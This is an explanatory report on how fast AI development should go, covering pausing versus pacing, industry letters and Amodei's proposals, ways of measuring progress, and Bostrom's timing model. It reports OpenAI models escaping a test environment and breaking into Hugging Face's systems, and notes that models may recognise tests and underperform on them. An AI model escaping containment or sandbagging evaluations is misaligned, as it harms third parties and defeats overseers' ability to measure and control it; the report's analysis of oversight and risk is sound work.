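# How fast should AI development go? Working out a reasonable collective pace

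## What it means to choose a pace for AI

The pace of AI development is the speed at which the most capable AI systems improve. This is different from the speed at which people adopt AI, since a hospital can spend years learning to use a model that its makers have long since surpassed. For most of the field's history, nobody set the pace of development. It depended on what researchers could invent, how many chips they could buy and how much money investors would put in. Since 2023, and especially in 2026, scientists, company heads and politicians have argued about the pace as something people could choose collectively.

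Suppose that every company and government able to build advanced AI could agree on one speed and trust the others to keep to it. Should they choose the present speed, a lower one, or zero? Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies at the frontier, a term for the most capable models at a given time and the firms that build them. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he also worries that within six to twelve months a badly behaved swarm of AI agents could take over the internet (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). If he is right about both, going too slowly and going too fast would both lead to deaths, and the best speed depends on how many each would cause.

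### Ban, pause, pacing and delayed release

People use "slowing AI down" for four policies with quite different effects.

A permanent ban forbids a kind of AI for good. A pause temporarily halts some or all work on more capable AI. Pacing means slowing improvement to a chosen rate without stopping it, and Amodei says it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Daniel Eth, a commentator on AI safety whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares pausing to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 miles per hour to 10,000, at least until someone knows how to switch it off.

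Delayed release does not restrict development. A company finishes a model, then holds it back or offers it only to a few customers. This happened a good deal in the United States in the summer of 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to split the release of GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers. Those measures controlled who could use finished models without limiting how fast either company built the next one.

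To illustrate the differences, suppose that at today's speed frontier models would reach a worrying level of ability in 24 months, and that companies normally sell a model as soon as they have it.

| Policy | Developers reach the level | Customers get it |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | month 24 | month 24 |
| Pause of six months, starting now | month 30 | month 30 |
| Pacing at half speed for one year | month 30 | month 30 |
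| Pacing at half speed throughout | month 48 | month 48 |
| Release delayed by three months | month 24 | month 27 |
| Permanent ban | never | never |

A six-month pause and a year at half speed cause the same delay, and half speed throughout causes four times as much, so pacing is not always the milder choice. During a pause, researchers can study only the models they already have, while under pacing they also get somewhat more capable ones, along with whatever dangers those bring. The figure in the pause row holds only if work resumes at its old speed. If chips and ideas pile up during the pause (an overhang), frontier capabilities could jump when it ends, which would cancel some of the six-month delay.

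The row for delayed release can mislead, because developers have the model at month 24 whatever customers are told. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) objects on these grounds to rules that only block dangerous deployments. Thieves might steal a company's discoveries before it has deployed anything. Waiting to slow down until danger is close is also risky, just as it is for a driver who plans to brake near the edge of a cliff, because the brakes may work less well than expected.

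### One company's speed and everyone's

A company that slows down alone does little to slow the frontier. In a second invented case, one firm leads its nearest rival by three months, then stops all work on new models for a year. The rival catches up after three months, and its models are the frontier from then on. The pause delays the frontier by three months, and the firm ends the year nine months behind.

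Experts told Nolan that no single company can credibly slow down by itself, and Amodei applies the same reasoning to countries. In a passage that Berkowitz (2026) quotes in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, he argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, because beyond that point the projects that haven't slowed down pull ahead.

If everybody agrees to slow by the same proportion, nobody loses their place and frontier capabilities arrive later. How fast humanity should go is therefore a separate question from what one firm should do while the rest race, and a person can consistently answer "half speed" to the first and "keep up" to the second. Much of the public argument confuses the two. People who ask "Why would China wait?" raise a serious doubt about whether anyone could reach an agreement, but they don't address what a good agreement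 would contain.

The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks the separation can be taken too far. In remarks that Mowshowitz reprints, he denies that the laboratories are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. He argues that once the danger is great enough, it is rational for a laboratory to stop alone, and that its stopping makes it easier for others to follow. Mowshowitz was not persuaded, though he wrote that he had become much less sure over the preceding two weeks.

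### Superintelligence, self-improvement and catastrophe

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Several leading companies say their goal is to build it. Most disputes about pace concern how fast to approach superintelligence, since few people would slow the whole industry just because chatbots were getting better.

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems, which then do the same. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, notes that companies have for years used models to speed up the arithmetic on their chips or write code to filter data. In its most extreme form, a model would design and train its successor, which would build the next, with no human taking part or understanding what happens. He writes that AI cannot yet do this but may be able to soon. Human researchers need time to read,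 sleep and hold meetings, and these delays have so far given people time to test each generation of models before the next. Full automation would remove that time. For this reason, the introduction to the Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self-improvement* treats the use of AI to design better AI as the biggest question in the debate.

People most fear that such a loop will lead to misalignment, where a system's goals or behaviour differ from what its developers intended. A small flaw in one generation could pass to the next and grow. The catastrophe probability is the chance that launching superintelligence, meaning putting it to full use, kills humanity or permanently takes away its power over its own future.

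Estimates of this number vary widely. In comments that Mowshowitz collected in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said that some experts put it at 2 to 20% and others at 90% or more. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, put the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction at around 40%, but warned that his figures were very rough and changed from day to day. These estimates are judgements, because no one has a way to measure the probability.

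Amodei argues that the probability of an AI catastrophe isn't fixed, because it depends on how carefully people train a model and how well they can inspect it. This matters more for choosing a pace than the exact probability does. If more time would improve either training or inspection, the probability depends partly on the pace itself. Otherwise, slowing down only delays the risk.

### How the question became practical

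In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called for a "public and verifiable" pause of at least six months, by all laboratories, in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The laboratories carried on. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense at that date, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and he compares studying them for such dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair objection to the timing, but it becomes a reason to pause once models can do those things, so the value of six months may depend greatly on when the pause happens.

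The institute's next major statement, in October 2025, set no fixed end date. It called for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until both scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it controllable and the public firmly supports the project. Because the prohibition would end if those conditions were met, it is a moratorium (an agreed halt until a set date or until a condition is met) and not a permanent ban, although newspapers and supporters often call it one. Over 50,000 people had signed when the Center for AI Safety described the statement in its newsletter, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time. The organisers' own poll, which Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, found that 64% of respondents agreed and 5% favoured the status quo. Critics such as the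 policy writer Dean Ball replied that the signers had not explained how anyone would carry out a moratorium. The statement also does not say who would decide that scientists agree.

In July 2026 Ball, by then working at OpenAI, signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its signers wrote that the world lacks the means to slow AI deliberately, the same gap Ball had complained of. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" to do it, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. "They don't want a pause," Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan after talking to many of them. He said they want the option of slowing later, with a third party to support it.

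The letter appeared shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It stood out because of who signed it. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives the number of signatories on the first day, which had grown to 1,386 by September. All were employees of frontier companies, and several were chief scientists. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the text, but support varied by company. According to a tally that Mowshowitz reproduces, which uses staff numbers from LinkedIn, about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the first evening, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. The letter is therefore good evidence that many senior people at these firms were worried, but weak evidence of what ordinary employees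 thought.

On 12 September 2026, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. He gave two reasons: AI had been speeding up its own development since about that summer, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a more capable swarm might do. He set out three steps, which need not come strictly in order.

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, without waiting for others.
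2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government help.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he ranked the possible agreements in the third step by difficulty. A ban on narrow, plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Shared testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still.

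Within nine hours the heads of three rival companies had backed him, though none proposed a specific speed. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns an AI laboratory, had stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown, but now wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

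### Three answers

President Donald Trump rejected an AI slowdown two days after CEOs called for one, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). His administration sees AI as a contest with China and light regulation as the way to keep the United States ahead. Others want to go ahead for the sake of AI itself. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and that a pause would scare off the investment that progress depends on.

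Those who want to pace AI development include Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and most of the people behind the July letter. They believe that AI's benefits are real and that stopping is neither possible nor desirable, but that safety work needs time to keep up with what the models can do. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk.

A third group wants to stop AI development. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says that making the risk very small will take many years. The best course, in Lifland's view, is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines a car in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and sees little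 comfort in driving at 50 kilometres an hour instead of 90. Senator Bernie Sanders has also demanded a pause, reminding the companies of their earlier promises to halt if they could not keep AI under control.

Despite the labels, two people can disagree about the policy and still want nearly the same speed. Lifland would resume work, as slowly as possible, if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race. Ball, who signed the July letter, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". Mowshowitz observes that many opponents of pacing do not expect explosive progress at all, so the fast but ordinary progress they picture is slower than what the signers would happily accept.

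Other disagreements are about facts. Wolajacy fears that AI development, once stopped, would be hard to start again. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this fear close to baffling because people are unlikely to forget about the technology if it is so valuable. How serious the drawbacks of a pause would be depends heavily on who is right, which is a separate question from how much either of them values progress or safety.

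### Working out an answer

Someone who has to set a pace, or to judge one that others propose, can take the problem in roughly this order.

1. Measure how fast the frontier is moving now. "Half speed" means nothing without a speed to halve.
2. Count what delay does to people alive today, some of whom will die of diseases that AI might have cured, and some of whom a hasty launch might kill.
3. Decide how much extra wealth is worth to people who already have enough, and whether people who may never be born count. These are questions of value, and they can reverse the result.
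4. Estimate how much safer AI becomes with each year of additional work.
5. Put a value on learning before committing, since the catastrophe probability is so uncertain that a year's evidence could move it a long way.
6. Separate the steps that people can take back from those they cannot. Caution is worth more in front of the second kind.
7. Look at what happened when scientists held back before, as biologists did with recombinant DNA in the 1970s and later with the editing of human embryos.
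8. Turn the chosen speed into a rule that companies can follow and outsiders can check.
9. Ask whether the rule still holds when a rival cheats, or never signs.

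## Measuring how fast AI is advancing

Limiting the pace of AI development requires a way to measure that pace. Researchers look at the resources that go into new models, what the finished models can do, how much AI research the models do themselves, and how widely people use them. The results differ greatly. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The same month, it found that OpenAI's progress, on another measure, had become about seven times faster. A rule to halve the pace would mean very different things under these two measures.

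### Computing power, money and people

Computing power, or compute, is the easiest input to count. Chips are expensive and large data centres are hard to hide, so auditors could check a company's figures. Spending and staff numbers are poorer measures. Compute gets cheaper, so a fixed budget buys more of it each year, and a researcher who directs several AI agents gets more done than the same person did in 2024.

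Developers also keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, defines a model's effective compute as its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Suppose training compute would grow fourfold a year, but governments froze it at today's level and did nothing else. Suppose also that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, with or without the freeze.

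| Years from now | Training compute, frozen | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute with the freeze | Effective compute without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 144 |
| 3 | 1 | 27 | 27 | 1,728 |

Effective compute still triples every year under the freeze. A tenfold gain takes 25 months instead of 11, so the freeze does slow progress, but an inspector who counted only training compute would report that progress had stopped.

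The example may overstate how much algorithms contribute. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) points out that many innovations help mainly in large training runs. In his hypothetical example, a technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient, but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If many techniques behave like that, freezing compute would also shrink the gains from new ideas.

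A freeze on training would not restrict other uses of compute. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were basing their rules on the scale of training just as companies turned to a different method, which lets models reason for longer when they answer.

### Task lengths and test scores

METR's best-known measure of capability is the time horizon, which it proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and worked out the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon can do about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the model takes to do them.

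METR first found that time horizons doubled every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a later update put the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

Once models can do nearly everything in the collection, the measure stops working. If the longest tasks take a person 20 hours and a model completes 90% of them, its horizon is above 20 hours, but there is no way to tell from the results whether it is 40 or 400. METR could add longer tasks, but it would have to find skilled people to spend weeks on each one. In April, Lee warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. By November, METR's own staff were making a similar complaint in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and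 colleagues, 2026).

Percentage scores flatten similarly. A model that goes from 90% to 95% on an exam has halved its errors, but on a chart the gain looks small next to an earlier jump from 30% to 60%. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, so that harder tests can measure progress after models master the easy ones. The best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Like an IQ point, a point on the index doesn't represent a fixed amount of ability, so gaining points twice as fast doesn't mean gaining ability twice as fast.

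Companies can train their models for whatever the tests measure. Epoch AI looked for the 2024 speed-up in four measures and did not find it in the one based on WeirdML, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI thinks one possible explanation is that companies had not focused their training on such conditions. High scores can also overstate how useful a model is. In METR's *Notes*, a series of short research updates, one team found that software project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code that passes a standard automated test.

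If there were a speed limit, a company close to it would want a low score rather than a high one, and could lower its score by giving its model too little time to think. A model that recognised the test might also underperform without being told to. METR's researchers report that recent models are increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests.

### METR's reading at Anthropic

METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, training compute and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

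Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4.

The effect of a "half speed" rule depends on how much Anthropic has sped up. If it now moves 1.9 times as fast as it did in 2024 and 2025, halving its speed would return it to roughly its old pace (0.95 times). If the true figure is 1.1, half speed would be 0.55 times the old pace. If it is 2.9, half speed would be 1.45 times the old pace, still too fast for people who objected to the pace in 2025.

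Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is the plausible cause. METR's interval extends to both sides of that threshold, so it does not show whether the threshold has been met. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing of 10 November that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, but it based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

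Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the remaining evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. As a result, nobody knows how well the finding applies to messier work.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist reads the public scores differently in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed once, in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later, in which case there is less reason to expect a second doubling. The public data fit this reading about as well as they fit METR's.

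### Pretraining loss

Developers train a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining the model learns to predict text, and in reinforcement learning it gets rewards for solving problems and behaving as its makers want. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts unseen text after pretraining. It is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word or word fragment that came next. Perfect prediction would give zero. Researchers also commonly report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss.

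In November 2026 OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gives the correct next fragment of text used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

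The ratio is so large partly because the earlier line is nearly flat, and that line misses much of the progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they were almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and from reasoning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

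The forum user gw (2026) offers another, more mundane explanation for the steep line in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. A company that is catching up moves quickly for a while and then slows. Mowshowitz also relays the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out, because OpenAI used only a small amount of test data. The capability indexes show no matching break in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative suggestion that the mismatch arises because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

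OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on loss. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing his company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He cautioned that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Companies at the limit would have a strong reason to push that stage harder.

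Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how fast models improve without a reduction in loss. Among 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, scores on the Epoch index rose 6.9 points a year with loss held constant, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best such models overall. This suggests that stopping all improvement in loss would cut the pace by about half at most. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to frontier companies. He also notes that a developer could raise a model's loss on purpose. For example, a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite loss, because it gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable.

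### AI doing AI research

Measures of automation come closest to what people fear about recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October its agents independently completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success varied widely by task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing the complex code that runs finished models.

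The average therefore depends on which tasks people delegate. For the same agents, it would be 52% if those two kinds of task were equally common, and about 66% if three quarters of the tasks were training checks. A company could raise or lower its average just by changing what it delegates.

Finishing more tasks doesn't speed up research by the same amount. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the researcher can at most double their output, because the other half still takes as long as before. OpenAI said in September, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, that overall progress would probably lag behind its counts of code and experiments for this kind of reason. Anthropic has reported an eightfold rise in the code its staff merge each day. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, takes this to mean that Anthropic's researchers are plausibly more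 than twice as productive, though some of his colleagues disagree.

Cotra works backwards from METR's estimate. If overall capabilities improve twice as fast and training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. She assumes that this rate depends equally on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

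Doubling the rate of progress through labour alone takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, so she guesses that AI now multiplies labour about tenfold, while Anthropic staff informally say twelvefold.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In May 2026 METR reviewed an earlier staff survey at Anthropic and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, citing the sample size, the wording, and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately. METR (2026) also found that some developers withhold tasks from trials when they expect AI to speed them up, which makes AI look less useful than it is.

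METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half, because a company with faster researchers has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments. His model makes progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. For example, if algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast as before with no extra experiment compute, labour must have grown more than fivefold. If experiment compute has tripled, labour need only have grown a little over twofold, and it accounts for 46% of the speed-up. If Tadepalli is right, restricting research compute would slow frontier development more than METR's estimate suggests.

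### Use by people and businesses

AI use outside the laboratories is spreading more gradually. A quarter of US businesses use it, though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% use it daily.

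These counts give the same weight to a firm where one clerk tidies emails with a chatbot and a firm that has given most of its programming to agents. They also cannot pass 100%, however much more people come to rely on AI. Revenue captures some of this difference in how heavily firms use AI. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate when he wrote in 2026. Revenue can still understate use, because competition from free models pushes prices down.

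The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that slow adoption limits how fast AI can change the world. After researchers invent a method, companies have to build products with it, workers have to learn to use them, and organisations have to rearrange their work. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the flow of work. In medicine and other fields where mistakes can kill, people have good reason to adopt AI even more slowly. On this view, society has years to adapt between a jump in AI test scores and most of its effects.

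The Census and Gallup figures fit that argument well, and the revenue figures less well. A larger problem with using the argument to choose a pace of development is that AI companies are the quickest to adopt their own models, and can use a new one for research before any customer has seen it. A model can also do harm without having any customers, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

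## Weighing delay for people alive today

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, many of the people who die waiting for it would otherwise have lived for a very long time. If it kills everyone because its developers hurried, the same people lose whatever years they had left. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares these losses to work out how long people should wait. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher best known for warning about human extinction, finds that for people alive today, a large risk of it is often worth accepting.

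He reaches this result on the person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist regardless of what we choose. He leaves the impersonal view, on which possible future people count as much as living ones, for later work.

### A fatal condition and a risky operation

Opponents of building superintelligence often compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom rejects the comparison because, without superintelligence, everyone alive today will still die, most of them within a few decades. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a bypass operation. Without surgery, the patient runs a small risk of dying each day. The operation carries a much larger risk, but if it succeeds, the patient gains years of better health. Waiting for a more skilful surgeon can be sensible, though not for too long, since the disease may kill the patient first.

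Bostrom starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. He puts the average person's remaining life at 40 years, since global life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median person is a little over 30. After a successful launch, he assumes, medicine would hold everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If *x* is the catastrophe probability, launching raises average lifespan when

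(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

or, in other words, when *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, about 97%.

The result is less extreme if superintelligence benefits people less. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even probability of catastrophe would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. Both exceed the 2 to 20% that some experts estimate. Somebody who accepts those estimates and cares only about average lifespan should therefore prefer launching now to never launching, but launching later is also possible and may be safer.

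### Waiting for a safer launch

A simplified version of Bostrom's timing model, made for this report, illustrates how the best waiting time depends on safety progress. Everyone faces the same yearly death rate before launch, *m* = 1/40, and expects to live *L* = 1,400 years after a successful launch. The probability of catastrophe, *p*, starts at 50% and falls continuously at the safety progress rate, *k*.

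If people wait another year, a share *m* of them die, and each of those loses a chance of 1 − *p* of living *L* more years. In return, the catastrophe probability falls by about *kp*, which is worth *kpL* years to the average person. Everyone also gets a year of ordinary life before the launch. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

*kpL* + 1 > *m*(1 − *p*)*L*

which is the same as

*p* > (*m* − 1/*L*) / (*k* + *m*).

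Once *p* has fallen to the value on the right, people should launch.

| Safety progress rate | Launch once the catastrophe probability is | Wait, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 69% | none |
| 3% a year | 44% | 4.1 years |
| 8% a year | 23% | 9.6 years |
| 10% a year | 19% | 9.5 years |
| 20% a year | 11% | 7.7 years |
| 50% a year | 5% | 4.8 years |

The longest wait in the table comes at middling rates of safety progress. When progress is very fast, the risk soon falls so low that more delay would gain little. When it is very slow, waiting loses more lives than the added safety is expected to save. At a rate of 1% a year, the starting risk of 50% is already below the 69% threshold, so in the model, the best choice is to launch immediately, despite a 50% chance of killing everyone.

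Bostrom defines 50% progress as halving the risk every year, whereas a continuous rate of 50% in the simplified model removes about 39% of the risk in a year. With his definition and a starting risk of 50%, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a wait of 3.9 years at 50% progress and 9.4 years at 10%.

Missing the best date by a few years matters little. In the simplified model with 10% progress, people can expect 700 more years on average if they launch at once, 899 if they wait 9.5 years, and 807 if they wait 20. Delay does worse than launching immediately only if it lasts more than about 27 years. Someone unsure of the best date therefore has good reason to err on the late side.

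A bigger problem is that a constant death rate of 1/40 per year gives the right average remaining lifespan but puts too many of the deaths in the near future. It implies that 205 million of the world's 8.2 billion people will die in the next year, when the real number is about 62 million, or 0.75%. Most people alive today are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. The harm of a short delay depends on how many people die during it, so Bostrom's model makes that harm look about three times as large as it is.

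If the simplified model uses a death rate of 0.75% instead, the best wait grows from zero to 25 years at 1% progress, from 9.5 to 21 years at 10%, and from 4.8 to 7 years at 50%. These longer waits are somewhat too long, because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age, so the best waits lie between the two sets of figures. Still, the advice to launch at once with a 50% risk comes largely from how the model spreads deaths over time.

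The real death rate also provides a test for a proposed delay. If the probability of catastrophe is 10%, waiting a year saves lives on average if it lowers that probability by more than about 0.7 percentage points. If the probability is 50%, the reduction only has to exceed about 0.4 points, because the people who die during the wait would have had only an even chance of surviving the launch.

### Impatience, better lives and the worst off

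The 97% figure gives a year of life a thousand years from now the same weight as next year, but many people care less about the distant future. At a discount rate of 3%, each year counts for about 3% less than the one before. By Bostrom's formulas, 1,400 expected years are then worth about 33 years at full value, and 40 expected years are worth about 18. With this discounting, launching now beats never launching only if the probability of catastrophe is below 44%, rather than 97%.

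The next table gives best waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Each column assumes a starting catastrophe probability and a yearly rate of safety progress, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. The last row gives the catastrophe probability that remains at launch under all these assumptions.

| Assumptions | 20% risk, 10% progress | 50% risk, 10% progress | 50% risk, 50% progress | 80% risk, 1% progress |
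|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifespan only | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 14.3 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years | 75.8 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | launch at once | 6.7 years | 3.2 years | 27.1 years |
| Diminishing value of extra years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years | 31.7 years |
| Risk remaining at launch | 17.9% | 20.6% | 4.2% | 58.1% |

Discounting lengthens most of the waits because it shrinks the reward for success but barely reduces the weight given to the danger of dying soon. A better life after launch shortens the waits and can reverse the effect of discounting, since an impatient person wants the better life sooner. With a 50% risk and 10% progress, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 years to 12.5 if life stays as good as it is now, but shortens it from 7.7 years to 5.7 if life becomes twice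 as good.

The prospect of better lives justifies an earlier launch only up to a point, because people who want to reach a wonderful future also have a strong reason to improve their chances of getting there. With a 3% discount rate and 10% progress, an immediate launch would be a mistake at any risk above 34%, however wonderful life might become afterwards.

The fourth row assumes that an extra decade is worth less to someone who already expects a thousand years than to someone who expects thirty. Using estimates from health economics, Bostrom makes the value of a life proportional to its discounted, quality-adjusted length raised to the power 0.74, so doubling the length makes it only 1.67 times as valuable. A person with these preferences would refuse a coin toss between twice as many years and immediate death, as most people would. This assumption lengthens the waits again, but only slightly.

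In the last column, the best plan is to wait almost 32 years and then take a 58% chance of killing everyone. The average still comes out higher because the survivors would live for so long if the plan succeeded.

Bostrom also considers giving extra weight to the worst off, which favors an earlier launch, though he does not calculate a date. Old and sick people may die before a later, safer launch, and people whose lives are going badly have less to lose. He finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

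Someone who thinks a life is complete at about seventy would want a later launch, because with an earlier one the young could lose years that matter and the old would gain little. Bostrom thinks this view confuses age with the poor health that usually comes with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

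His argument about the worst off depends on them getting the treatments. If a poor person has 40 years left and the new medicine never reaches their village, an early launch exposes them to the risk of catastrophe and gives them little in return. In that case, giving priority to the worst off favours a later launch, or at least a firm plan, made before launch, for sharing the benefits.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

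Safety research will probably progress unevenly. Until someone builds a superintelligent system, researchers can study only weaker ones. After that, they can test the system itself under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, then diminishing returns as researchers use up the easier ideas.

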